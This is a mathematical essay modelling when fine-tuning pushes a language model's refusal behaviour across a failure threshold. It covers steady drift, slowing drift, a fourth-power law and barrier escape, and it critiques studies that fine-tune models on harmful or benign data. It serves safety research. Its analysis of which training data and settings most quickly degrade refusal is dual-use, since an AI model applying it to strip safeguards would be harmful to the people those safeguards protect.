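Li's experiments measure how far the weights of image classifiers move. They don't test refusal in a language model, and a model's weights can move a long way without making it less safe. But the experiments include a direct attempt at the kind of simplification that a first-passage model of refusal requires. Li built one-dimensional stand-ins for the networks, using the gradients and curvature measured at the starting state along the noisiest direction. One version used Gaussian noise and the other used the actual order of the batches. The version with the actual order had smaller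 errors in 20 of 24 cases, but both missed the restricted mean exit time by more than 100% in every case of the first experiment. Li's comparison doesn't show how much of the error comes from using one dimension and how much comes from assuming that gradients and curvature measured at the start still apply later.

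## Crossing times when training drifts toward failure

Given a safety coordinate's drift and noise level, we can calculate when it will reach its boundary. The result depends mostly on how the drift changes during training. If the drift is constant, the distribution of crossing times has a simple formula. If the drift slows down, the crossing comes later and is less predictable. If it speeds up, as some researchers expect for refusal, most of the damage comes late in the run.

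### Steady drift

Let $X$ be a coordinate that starts at 0 and moves toward a boundary at distance $a$:

$$dX_t = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t .$$

To keep the formulas short, $\sigma$ now includes the factor $\sqrt{\eta/B}$ that the earlier one-coordinate equation wrote separately. If $\mu$ is positive, the first time $T$ at which $X$ reaches $a$ has the density

$$f(t) = \frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu t)^2}{2\sigma^2 t}\right).$$

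The cosmology paper *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017) dates this formula to 1915 and credits it to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. Statisticians call it the inverse Gaussian distribution.

The probability density of the first crossing time is $a/t$ times the normal density for being at $a$ at time $t$. The factor $a/t$ removes the paths that had already reached $a$. The same rule holds exactly for the random walkers that started six steps from a boundary. A walker that isn't stopped at the boundary has a 26.7% probability of being there at step 8, and 6/8 of that, or 20%, is the probability of arriving for the first time at that step.

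The noise averages to zero, so the average of $X_t - \mu t$ is zero. This remains true at the random crossing time $T$ because very late crossings are rare enough. Since $X_T = a$, the mean crossing time is $E[T] = a/\mu$.

For the variance, the noise part $X_t - \mu t$ has an average square of $\sigma^2 t$. At the crossing it equals $a - \mu T$, which gives

$$E\big[(a-\mu T)^2\big] = \sigma^2 E[T].$$

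The left side is $\mu^2$ times the variance of $T$. The results are

$$E[T] = \frac{a}{\mu}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(T) = \frac{a\sigma^2}{\mu^3}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{a\mu},$$

where CV is the coefficient of variation. For the walkers, $a = 6$, $\mu = 0.5$ and the variance of one step is 0.75, so the formulas give a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 6, as before. The skewness is three times the CV, so a highly variable failure time also has a long right tail. With no drift at all, the density remains valid but its mean and variance are infinite, as *Identification for Inverse Gaussian Channels* (2026) points out.

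The share of runs that have crossed by time $t$ is

$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu t - a}{\sigma\sqrt t}\right) + e^{2\mu a/\sigma^2}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu t + a}{\sigma\sqrt t}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the occupancy probability at time $t$. The second is the share that crossed earlier and have since come back. At the mean crossing time, occupancy is always 50%. With a CV of 0.08, another 1.6% of runs have crossed and returned, and with a CV of 0.5 another 9.4% have. The distinction between crossing and occupancy therefore matters little when drift dominates.

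### What halving the learning rate should do

Under SGD, the drift per step is $\eta\mu$ and the variance per step is $\eta^2 s^2/B$, where $s$ is the single-example noise from the earlier equation. Putting these into the formulas gives the failure step $N$:

$$E[N] = \frac{a}{\eta\mu}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}^2 = \frac{\eta s^2}{B a \mu}.$$

Halving the learning rate doubles the mean failure step and divides the CV by $\sqrt2$. In the earlier invented model, the mean would go from 1,000 steps to 2,000, the standard deviation from 79 to 112, and the CV from 0.079 to 0.056. If the learning rate changes during the run, the tester has to stretch the learning-rate schedule over twice as many steps for a fair comparison.

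Adam should behave the same way when noise dominates, because its average step and its random step are both proportional to $\eta$. However, quadrupling the batch size halves the CV under SGD, while under Adam it divides the CV by only $\sqrt2$ and also halves the mean failure step.

The prediction about the mean is not very informative, because almost any account in which smaller steps do less damage would predict a later failure. The prediction about the CV tests whether gradient noise causes the differences between runs. If each run instead had its own fixed drift, perhaps because the random seed also sets the starting values of the LoRA matrices, halving the learning rate would double every run's failure step and leave the CV unchanged. If both causes were present, with say a CV of 0.1 from differences in drift and 0.079 from gradient noise, the total would fall from 0.127 to 0.115, instead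 of to the 0.090 expected from gradient noise alone.

Measuring the CV takes many runs. If the failure times are roughly normal, a tester would need about 65 seeds at each learning rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the CV by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Fraser and colleagues ran five seeds, more than most.

If a histogram of failure times looks inverse Gaussian, that would support using the inverse Gaussian formula to summarize the data, but it would not establish that the drift was steady. *First-passage time of a Brownian motion* (2023) constructs other random processes that have exactly the same distribution of crossing times as a process with steady drift.

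### Why the drift might change

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive the drift of an alignment score, the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, which is close to the refusal rate. They assume that training on one prompt affects the answers to others in a roughly fixed pattern, and find that the score's average change per step is proportional to the learning rate, plus smaller terms.

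Their full formula sums over every position in an answer. A simplified version treats the answer as a single token and ignores similarities between tokens. If $p$ is the probability of refusal, it becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\big[D - pA + (1-p)C\big].$$

$D$ measures how much more the training data resemble refusals than harmful answers. $A$ measures how uniform the model's refusals are, and $C$ measures the same for its harmful answers. Each is close to 1 if the model nearly always begins that kind of answer the same way. Huang and colleagues call $D$ the driving force and the other two terms the rebound force. For a model that nearly always refuses, the rebound force pushes toward failure, and it is stronger when the refusals are more uniform.

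The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.02 at 98% refusal and 0.25 at 50%, so the same push lowers refusal almost 13 times as fast at 50%. If the bracket stayed constant, refusal would follow a logistic curve. This gives some theoretical support for the logistic link function, which lets refusal fall suddenly while the coordinate moves steadily.

The bracket does not stay constant, however. It shrinks as refusal falls, and reaches zero at

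$$p^* = \frac{C+D}{A+C}.$$

With $A = 0.5$, $C = 0.1$ and neutral training data ($D = 0$), refusal would settle at 17%. The real $A$ and $C$ would change during training, so this number only illustrates why a push toward failure could weaken before refusal reaches zero.

### Drift that slows toward a resting level

The simplest model of slowing drift is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process,

$$dX_t = k(m - X_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t ,$$

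in which the coordinate drifts toward a resting level $m$ at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. Suppose that it starts at zero and that $m$ is beyond the boundary $a$. (If $m$ falls short of $a$, only noise can carry the coordinate across, which is a different problem.) Without noise, the path is $x(t) = m(1 - e^{-kt})$. Setting this equal to $a$ gives the crossing time

$$t^* = \frac1k \log\frac{m}{m-a}.$$

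A forecaster who extrapolated the initial speed $km$ would predict a crossing time of $a/(km)$, which is always too early. The table uses $a = 4$, $k = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. Its last column divides the scatter in position at $t^*$ by the drift speed at the boundary, an approximation that works when the noise is small.

| Resting level $m$ | Forecast from initial speed | Noise-free crossing time | Approximate CV |
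|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.04 |
| 4.2 | 0.95 | 3.04 | 0.12 |

When the resting level $m$ is only slightly beyond the boundary, the coordinate crosses the boundary slowly, so a small random push changes the crossing time a lot. The crossing time is then also very sensitive to $m$. For example, raising $m$ from 4.2 to 4.4 shortens the crossing time from 3.04 to 2.40.

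For small noise, halving the learning rate still doubles the mean failure step and divides the CV by $\sqrt2$, because $k$ and $m$ do not depend on the learning rate and $\sigma$ is proportional to its square root. The learning-rate test can therefore provide evidence that gradient noise causes the spread, but it cannot establish that the drift is steady.

The full distribution is harder to obtain. A change of variables turns the problem into ordinary Brownian motion $W_u$, with $\sigma W_u$ crossing the moving boundary

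$$m - (m-a)\sqrt{1+2ku}, \qquad u = \frac{e^{2kt}-1}{2k}.$$

*Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024) notes that the crossing time of Brownian motion has an explicit distribution only for constant or straight-line boundaries. The boundary here is curved unless $m = a$, so a forecaster generally has to compute the distribution numerically.

Cao and colleagues' median curve rose steeply and then levelled off near 22 points, which looks like slowing drift. If 22 points is the resting level, the formula implies that a 20-point threshold takes four times as long to reach as a 10-point threshold. Interpolated between measurements, the curve reaches 10 points at about step 28 and 20 points at step 100, which is 3.6 times as long. This is weak evidence, because the curve combines many models and datasets, and a falling learning rate would also flatten it.

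Estimating the resting level early is risky. In Asif and Amiri's ordinary fine-tuning run, the measure they call alignment started at 0.91 and had fallen by 0.12 after 200 steps and by 0.18 after 400. These two drops fit a resting level 0.24 below the start, so alignment should never fall much below 0.67. After 1,000 steps it was 0.63. Someone who had set the boundary at 0.65 would have concluded at step 400 that the run was safe.

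### The fourth-power law

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer et al., February 2026) argues that movement toward failure instead accelerates. It starts from the puzzle that fine-tuning on harmless data often damages a model's safety. Only a few directions among the model's billions of weights seem to matter much for safety, and a random update would hardly move the weights in those directions.

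The measure of damage is the average fall in the log-probability of safe answers. Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model, with weights $\theta^*$, already answers exactly as it should. Any small change $\delta$ in the weights then causes a loss of about

$$\ell(\delta) = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta ,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the answers. There is no term proportional to $\delta$, because $\theta^*$ is already the best point. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, use the same formula to describe the weight changes that keep the loss within a set limit, which form an ellipsoid around the original model. Failure is then the moment at which training leaves the ellipsoid.

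Write $g$ for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, $H$ for the matrix of its second derivatives, and $P$ for the projection onto the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues' Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. *Low-rank sensitivity.* Almost all of $F$ is concentrated in $d$ directions, each with an eigenvalue of at least $\lambda$. The remaining eigenvalues add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
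2. *Initial orthogonality.* The fine-tuning gradient at the start is almost at right angles to those directions, so $\lVert Pg\rVert \le \varepsilon$.
3. *Curvature coupling.* The gradient turns toward the sensitive directions as training proceeds, with $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,Hg\rVert \ge \gamma$.

Under gradient flow, the noise-free version of training, the weights follow

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}Hg + O(t^3).$$

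The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so movement into them comes mainly from the second term and grows with the square of time. The loss grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with the fourth power of time.

A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-x - cxy$, and let only $y$ matter for safety, with a safety loss of $\frac12\lambda y^2$. At the starting point $(0,0)$, the gradient points entirely along $x$. But once $x$ has grown, the fine-tuning loss also slopes along $y$. Early in training, $x \approx t$ and $y \approx ct^2/2$, so the safety loss is about

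$$\frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}.$$

With $\lambda = 4$ and $c = 0.1$, this is 0.005 at time 1 and 0.08 at time 2.

A tester who tolerates a loss of $\ell$ can invert the law to get

$$t = \left(\frac{8\ell}{\gamma^2}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Tolerating sixteen times as much loss only doubles the crossing time. A developer would have to reduce $\gamma$ by a factor of four to get twice as many steps at the same learning rate. Because of the fourth root, measurement errors have less effect on the predicted time, and misjudging the tolerable loss by 10% changes it by only about 2.5%.

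Acceleration also reduces the effect of noise on the crossing time. A coordinate that grows with the square of time crosses the boundary at twice its average speed, so with ordinary noise added, the CV of its crossing time is about half that of a coordinate that moves at constant speed and covers the same distance in the same time.

### Problems with the argument

The main text of *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives the loss as at least a constant times $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$. This counts $\lambda$ twice, because $\gamma$ measures the turning of the gradient already weighted by $F^{1/2}$. In the two-weight example, $\gamma$ is $\sqrt\lambda\,c$, or 0.2, and $\gamma^2t^4/8$ gives the correct loss of 0.005 at time 1. Multiplying by $\lambda$ again would give 0.02. The appendix derives $\gamma^2t^4$. The extra $\lambda$ doesn't change the power of time, but anyone who used the main-text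 formula to compare models would overstate the effect of sharp curvature.

A more serious gap concerns the error terms. The quadratic formula for the loss has an error that grows with the cube of the distance moved, and that distance is proportional to $t$, so the error is of order $t^3$. Springer and colleagues subtract this error from a term of order $t^4$ and conclude that the result still grows like $t^4$. But $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

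The fourth power can probably still be justified. If moving along the initial gradient has no first-order effect on the safe answers, their probabilities change only in proportion to $t^2$. The loss is quadratic in those changes, so we would usually expect it to grow as $t^4$. But the coefficient may not be $\gamma^2/8$, because the change in probabilities comes from both the turning of the path, which $\gamma$ measures, and the second-order effect of continuing along the initial gradient. These two effects could reinforce each other or partly cancel.

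The law also applies only during a limited period. Any small initial component in the sensitive directions produces steady movement, and the movement caused by the path's turning exceeds it only after a time proportional to $\varepsilon/\gamma$. Later, higher-order terms dominate. Springer and colleagues prove that such a period exists when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but they do not prove that it lasts until a real model fails.

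Even with a valid coefficient, the result would be a lower bound on the loss, so it would give the latest time at which the loss reaches a given level. The loss could get there much sooner. A company that wants to know how long it can safely train needs an upper bound on the loss, which gives the earliest such time.

Log-probability also differs from refusal. Suppose that refusal falls from 98% to 90%. The average loss must then be at least

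$$0.98\log\frac{0.98}{0.90} + 0.02\log\frac{0.02}{0.10} \approx 0.051 .$$

The loss must be at least 0.595 for the refusal rate to fall to 50%. If the loss grew with the fourth power of time and stayed at the minimum for each refusal rate, the model would take only 1.85 times as long to reach 50% as to reach 90%. Fourth-power growth could therefore explain a sudden collapse. But the loss can be much larger than the minimum, for example if the model still refuses but words its refusals differently. So a large loss does not establish that refusal has failed, although a small one guarantees that it has hardly changed. Springer and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound on the loss, so it is not enough by itself to predict a failure of refusal.

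Finally, like any prediction from gradient flow, the law gives every seed the same failure time. Real step sizes may also change how the gradient turns. In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied how much of SGD's gradient lies along the sharpest directions of the training loss. This overlap tends to fall at first, then rise, and eventually stabilize at a high level. They did not study the sharp directions of safety, but their result is a reason not to assume that overlap with those directions grows smoothly from the first step.

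### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues first checked for low-rank sensitivity. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers, randomly projected them to 4,096 dimensions, and found that the eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrices fell off sharply in every layer. Part of this drop was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

Guo and colleagues made a more informative comparison, using 100 safety examples and 100 science questions on the same model before its safety training. The largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety, compared with 27% for science. This supports the first part of the condition. Their other measurements make it harder to treat $\lambda$ as a constant. Safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples,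 the largest eigenvalue in one of the last layer's weight matrices rose 11.2-fold for safety but only 1.2-fold for science. In their appendix, Springer and colleagues allow the Fisher matrix to change during training, and the fourth-power result still holds if the sensitive directions rotate slowly enough compared with $\gamma$. It is not known whether they do in a real model.

The second experiment used an overlap score. For each weight matrix, Springer and colleagues took the total change $\Delta W$ from fine-tuning, compressed it to a vector $z$ with the same random projection, and computed

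$$\text{overlap} = z^\top F z .$$

Apart from a factor of one half, this approximates the quadratic loss formula. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another language model rate the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful prompts from 1 to 5:

| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
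| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples selected to do harm | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

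After full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the harmful answers than for the first three datasets. It did not separate the selected Alpaca examples from the harmless data, although they raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection added too much noise, or that Alpaca is too varied. They also place school mathematics in the low-overlap group, even though it raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, nearly as much as the bad advice did.

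With LoRA, the score did not track harmfulness clearly in either model. Springer and colleagues think LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weights, so that the Fisher matrix of the original model is no longer a good guide. This is a considerable limitation because many customers fine-tune with LoRA. Two of Llama's LoRA runs also scored slightly lower on harmfulness than the original model, which fits poorly with their claim that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness.

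The experiment doesn't test whether the loss grows as a fourth power, because each run contributes only one overlap score and one harmfulness rating, both from the end of training. The overlap score also requires a finished fine-tuning run, which limits its value as advance warning. At best, the results support the claim that movement in the sensitive directions damages safety. They don't show whether that movement began immediately or developed through curvature.

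Measuring $\gamma$ would come closer to a test. The theory requires only the vector $Hg$, which a researcher can approximate by computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, computing the gradient again, and dividing the change in the gradient by the size of the move. Springer and colleagues write that second-order analysis still takes too much computation, which is true of the full matrix $H$ but not of $Hg$. If the sensitive directions contain nearly all of $F$, $\gamma^2$ is about the squared rate at which a safe answer's log-probability changes along $Hg$, averaged over a set of safe answers. Estimating it takes a few hundred gradient computations, which is much less computation than testing refusal at many checkpoints.

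### Does training start at right angles to safety?

The fourth-power law holds only if fine-tuning has almost no direct effect on safety at the start, and some evidence suggests otherwise. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) defines a direction from the aligned model back toward its behaviour at an earlier stage of training. In its main experiments, the change in the model's internal activity had a cosine similarity of 0.43 with this direction after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along the direction reduced the rate of harmful answers after 100 steps from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the intended task, so this movement seems to contribute to the loss of safety.

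A cosine of 0.43 is far from a right angle, but it describes internal activity, not weights, and the reversion direction need not lie among the sensitive directions of the Fisher matrix. The rise between step 1 and step 20 could even reflect the path turning somewhat. A reasonable reading is that both mechanisms operate, the direct one from the start.

Asif and Amiri also found that when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, gradient updates were not orthogonal to the directions that control refusal, and interference between the task and safety rose sharply during training. However, harmful examples are a poor test of initial orthogonality because they push directly against refusal. Springer and colleagues' theory is mainly about data that seem unrelated to safety.

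Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of why fine-tuning on a few examples can change unrelated behaviour. For a squared-error loss, they prove a lower bound on these side effects that depends on how much the directions available for learning the new examples overlap with those that affect other behaviour. The bound holds even if the gradient does not turn. If this overlap explains the loss of refusal, the coordinate drifts directly toward failure and the loss should grow with the square of time.

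### Telling the mechanisms apart from early loss

The growth of the loss early in training can help distinguish these explanations. We assume the locally quadratic model, $\ell = \frac12\delta^\top F\delta$, and plain SGD with a constant learning rate $\eta$, so the training time after $n$ steps is $t = \eta n$.

With noise alone, the weights wander, and the variance of their position grows in proportion to the number of steps. If $\Sigma_1$ is the covariance of the gradient from a single example, the average loss is

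$$E[\ell] = \frac{\eta^2 n}{2B}\operatorname{tr}(F\Sigma_1).$$

With direct drift, the displacement is $-\eta n g$, so $\ell = \frac12\eta^2n^2\,g^\top Fg$. With drift caused only by curvature, the displacement in the sensitive directions is $\frac12\eta^2n^2Hg$, so $\ell = \frac18\eta^4n^4\,(Hg)^\top F(Hg)$. On a log-log plot of loss against step, direct drift gives a straight line with slope 2 and curvature-driven drift gives one with slope 4, compared with slope 1 for the expected loss of a random walk without drift.

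| Cause of movement | Slope | Halving the learning rate, same step | Doubling the batch size, same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 1 | Loss divided by 4 | Loss halved |
| Direct drift | 2 | Loss divided by 4 | No change |
| Curvature-induced drift | 4 | Loss divided by 16 | No change |

The last two columns matter because real training mixes the three causes. Here is an invented run in which noise, direct drift and curvature contribute equally at step 100 and act in separate directions. Losses are in units of 0.00001:

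| Step | From noise | From direct drift | From curvature | Total | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.101 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 50 | 250 | 6,250 | 6,550 | 3.9 |

A tester who looked only near step 100 would see a slope close to 2 and might conclude that direct drift caused the loss, although it accounts for only a third of it. If direct and curvature-induced drift share sensitive directions, the loss also includes a term proportional to $n^3$, which can be positive or negative.

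Averaging repeated runs can remove most of the noise. If a tester trains the same original model with 16 different seeds, averages the weights at a given step and measures the averaged model's loss, the noise term should shrink to a sixteenth while the drift terms stay the same. This works only while the runs are close enough to their starting point for the quadratic formula to hold.

Ordinary training settings can also produce slopes that look like curvature. Many recipes begin with a warm-up in which the learning rate rises linearly from zero. The total distance moved under direct drift is then proportional to $n^2$, and the loss to $n^4$, even if the gradient never changes direction. Plotting the loss against the cumulative learning rate instead of the step number restores the slope of 2. Momentum has a similar effect for roughly the first ten steps when $\beta = 0.9$, because the velocity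 is still building up. Adam rescales each weight separately, so these slopes would have to be rederived for AdamW runs.

The slopes describe the fall in log-probability, not the refusal rate. The log-probability loss starts at its minimum of zero, so even direct drift raises it only quadratically. The refusal rate usually starts somewhat below 100% and can fall in proportion to the drift from the first step, so its slope under direct drift would be 1. Log-probability is also easier to measure early in training. A tester can compute it for a stored set of safe answers without generating or judging new text, and it changes continuously, while a refusal rate on 440 prompts can change only in steps of 0.2 percentage points.

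## Crossing times when noise must overcome a barrier

The average effect of training sometimes keeps a model on the safe side of the boundary. In the slowing-drift model, this happens when the coordinate's resting level falls short of the boundary. A run then fails only if gradient noise pushes it across. This situation is plausible when a developer mixes refusals into the training data. Peng and colleagues did so with 100 safe examples, which kept Llama-2 inside its safety basin.

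When noise must push a model over a barrier, the average crossing time grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the noise strength. The learning rate affects the noise, so a small change in the learning rate can greatly change the crossing time. But ordinary fine-tuning may have no barrier, because the training loss does not necessarily penalize a model for no longer refusing harmful requests.

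### Kramers' formula

Write the drift of a safety coordinate as the downhill slope of a potential $V$:

$$dX_t = -V'(X_t)\,dt + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,dW_t, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\eta s^2}{2B}.$$

As before, $s$ is the noise from a single example. The potential has a minimum at $x_s$, where the model is safe, and a higher point at $x_b$ that the coordinate must pass on its way to failure. The barrier height is $h = V(x_b) - V(x_s)$.

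Let $w(x)$ be the average time to reach a target $c$ beyond the barrier, starting from $x$. In a short time $dt$, the coordinate moves by $-V'dt$ on average, with variance $2\varepsilon\,dt$. The remaining wait must therefore satisfy

$$\varepsilon w'' - V'w' = -1 .$$

Multiplying by $e^{-V/\varepsilon}$ and integrating twice gives

$$w(x) = \frac1\varepsilon\int_x^c e^{V(z)/\varepsilon}\int_{-\infty}^z e^{-V(y)/\varepsilon}\,dy\,dz .$$

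When $\varepsilon$ is small, nearly all of the inner integral comes from $y$ close to the minimum, and nearly all of the outer one from $z$ close to the top of the barrier. Replacing $V$ by a parabola at each point leaves two Gaussian integrals, and their product is Kramers' formula:

$$E[T] \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{V''(x_s)\,|V''(x_b)|}}\;e^{h/\varepsilon}.$$

The average time to reach the top of the barrier is half the average time to cross it, because a run at the top is as likely to fall back as to cross.

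*Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews the formula's proofs and the conditions under which it holds. The drift must be the slope of a potential, and the noise must be equally strong everywhere and in every direction, and weak compared with the barrier. The potential must have nonzero curvature at both the minimum and the top of the barrier. In many dimensions, the top is the lowest pass between the two valleys, and the formula uses the curvature there in every direction. Mathematicians fully proved the many-dimensional version only in 2004.

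A safety threshold need not sit at the top of anything. It can lie partway up a slope, as it does in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process when the resting level falls short. The same double integral then gives

$$E[T] \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{k\,u}\;e^{u^2/2},$$

where $k$ is the rate of return to the resting level and $u$ is the distance to the threshold in standard deviations of the coordinate's long-run scatter. At $u = 4$ and $k = 1$, this is about 1,870 units of training time, and the exact integral gives 2,020. A run that crosses this kind of threshold soon slides back, whereas a run that passes over a real barrier tends to stay failed.

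### A small change in noise

Take the invented potential $V(x) = 10(x^2-1)^2$, with a safe minimum at $-1$, a failed one at $+1$ and a barrier of height 10 between them. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 1$ at a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 32. Kramers' formula gives the average number of steps to reach the failed minimum:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Barrier / noise | Average failure step | Chance of failure within 1,000 steps |
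|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32 | 10 | 2,450,000 | 0.04% |
| 0.00125 | 32 | 8 | 265,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.001 | 16 | 5 | 16,500 | 6% |
| 0.002 | 32 | 5 | 8,200 | 11% |

Raising the learning rate by 25% reduces the time to failure by a factor of nine. Under steady drift, the same increase would reduce it by only 20%.

The formula is less accurate in the last two rows, where the exact integral gives waits about 11% longer than the formula does. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) uses a potential of the same shape and also treats the formula as an approximation when the noise is about a fifth of the barrier. Misjudging the barrier has a much larger effect than this error. In the first row, a barrier 10% higher with the same curvatures would make the wait about 2.7 times as long.

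### Why the waiting times are exponential

The last column of the table assumes that waiting times follow an exponential distribution. Berglund explains this by dividing the run into long blocks of equal length. Within each block, the coordinate almost always returns to the bottom of the valley, so every block is a fresh attempt with the same small chance $p$ of escape. The probability of surviving $n$ blocks is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. The mathematician Martin Day proved the limiting result in 1983: as the noise goes to zero,

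$$P\big(T > r\,E[T]\big) \to e^{-r}$$

for every positive $r$.

Exponentially distributed crossing times have a coefficient of variation of 1, however small the learning rate, compared with 0.08 in the earlier steady-drift example. About one run in twenty fails within the first 5% of the average wait, and another one in twenty lasts more than three times the average. A single test run is therefore of little use for predicting when the next one will fail.

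The process is also memoryless, so a run that has survived 10,000 steps is no more likely to fail soon than it was after 1,000. Its safety coordinate shows no trend that a tester could extrapolate. The final climb over the barrier is fast compared with the wait before it, so even frequent checks might catch it only shortly before the failure.

### How far the formula carries over to neural networks

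Many settings of a neural network's weights can fit the data equally well, so its minima are often flat in some directions. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, extend the formula to this case, partly because they want to know how long a learned behaviour survives further training. They measure the roominess of a valley by the volume of weights with loss below a small level $v$, which shrinks roughly like $v^\lambda$. An ordinary minimum in $d$ dimensions has $\lambda = d/2$, and a flatter one has a smaller $\lambda$. Apart from a possible logarithmic factor, the average wait is then proportional to

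$$\varepsilon^{\lambda - d/2}\,e^{h/\varepsilon}.$$

If 60 of 100 directions are exactly flat, $\lambda$ is 20 and the first factor is $\varepsilon^{-30}$. Halving the noise then multiplies the wait by about a billion, in addition to the exponential effect, because the valley is wide and the pass is narrow, so a wandering run rarely gets out. An equally flat pass would probably cancel much of this factor, but the theorem excludes that case.

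Wang and Zhu assume that the noise is the same in all directions, which is far from true of SGD. With $N$ training examples, the gradient noise at any given weights spans at most $N-1$ directions, so 100 examples leave nearly all of a model's billions of directions without noise. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) proves bounds on the average exit time that hold even if only one direction has noise, but they are too wide for forecasting. For a one-dimensional quadratic loss with unit curvature, a boundary at distance 1 on each side and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average exit time from the centre is 66 time units, while the lower bound is 5 and the upper bound is about $5\times10^{34}$.

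The strength of the noise also changes with the loss. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes work in which the escape rate depends on a power of the ratio between the loss at the pass and the loss at the minimum. A one-dimensional calculation shows why. If the noise variance is $2\kappa L(x)$ instead of $2\varepsilon$, the barrier in the exponent becomes the integral of $L'/(\kappa L)$, and the wait is roughly proportional to

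$$\left(\frac{L(x_b)}{L(x_s)}\right)^{1/\kappa}.$$

If the loss is 0.5 at the minimum and 1 at the pass, and $\kappa = 0.1$, this factor is 1,024. Measuring the noise at the minimum and assuming it is constant would give 22,000.

The exponential dependence has some experimental support. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) trained a linear network with 170 weights to learn two features in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. From a random start, the network reached the best solution in about 10 epochs. When they started it in a minimum where it had learned only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. When they varied the learning rate over a tenfold range, the logarithm of the escape time was almost exactly linear in $B/\eta$ ($R^2 = 0.991$).

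The height of the barrier was much harder to predict. The fitted value was 0.15, compared with 0.003 along the lowest path in the loss landscape. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the network can move. The fitted value also depends on the constant that converts $\eta/B$ into a noise level. A fifty-fold error in the exponent would make a forecast useless, so a forecaster would have to fit the barrier to observed escapes, which requires runs that fail.

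### When one large jump is enough

Under Gaussian noise, a run climbs the barrier through many small pushes that happen to point the same way. If the noise has heavy tails, a single extreme batch can carry the weights across in one step. The chance of a gradient error larger than $z$ falls like $z^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the tail index, so extreme errors are more common when $\alpha$ is smaller. For $\alpha$ below 2, the variance is infinite.

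SGD multiplies the gradient error by the learning rate $\eta$. A jump of distance $a$ in one step therefore requires an error of at least $a/\eta$, which has a probability proportional to $(\eta/a)^\alpha$. The average number of steps before such a jump is roughly proportional to $(a/\eta)^\alpha$, so it depends on the width of the valley but not on the height of the barrier.

Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues (2019), in *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, built on earlier work that had modelled SGD as a continuous process with jumps. For a valley reaching a distance $a$ on each side and noise of amplitude $\kappa$, the continuous result is

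$$E[T] \approx \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{a}{\kappa}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $a = 1$, doubling $\kappa$ from 0.01 to 0.02 shortens the average wait from 750 to 265. Nguyen and colleagues added a condition on the step size under which the discrete process has nearly the same exit probabilities as the continuous one.

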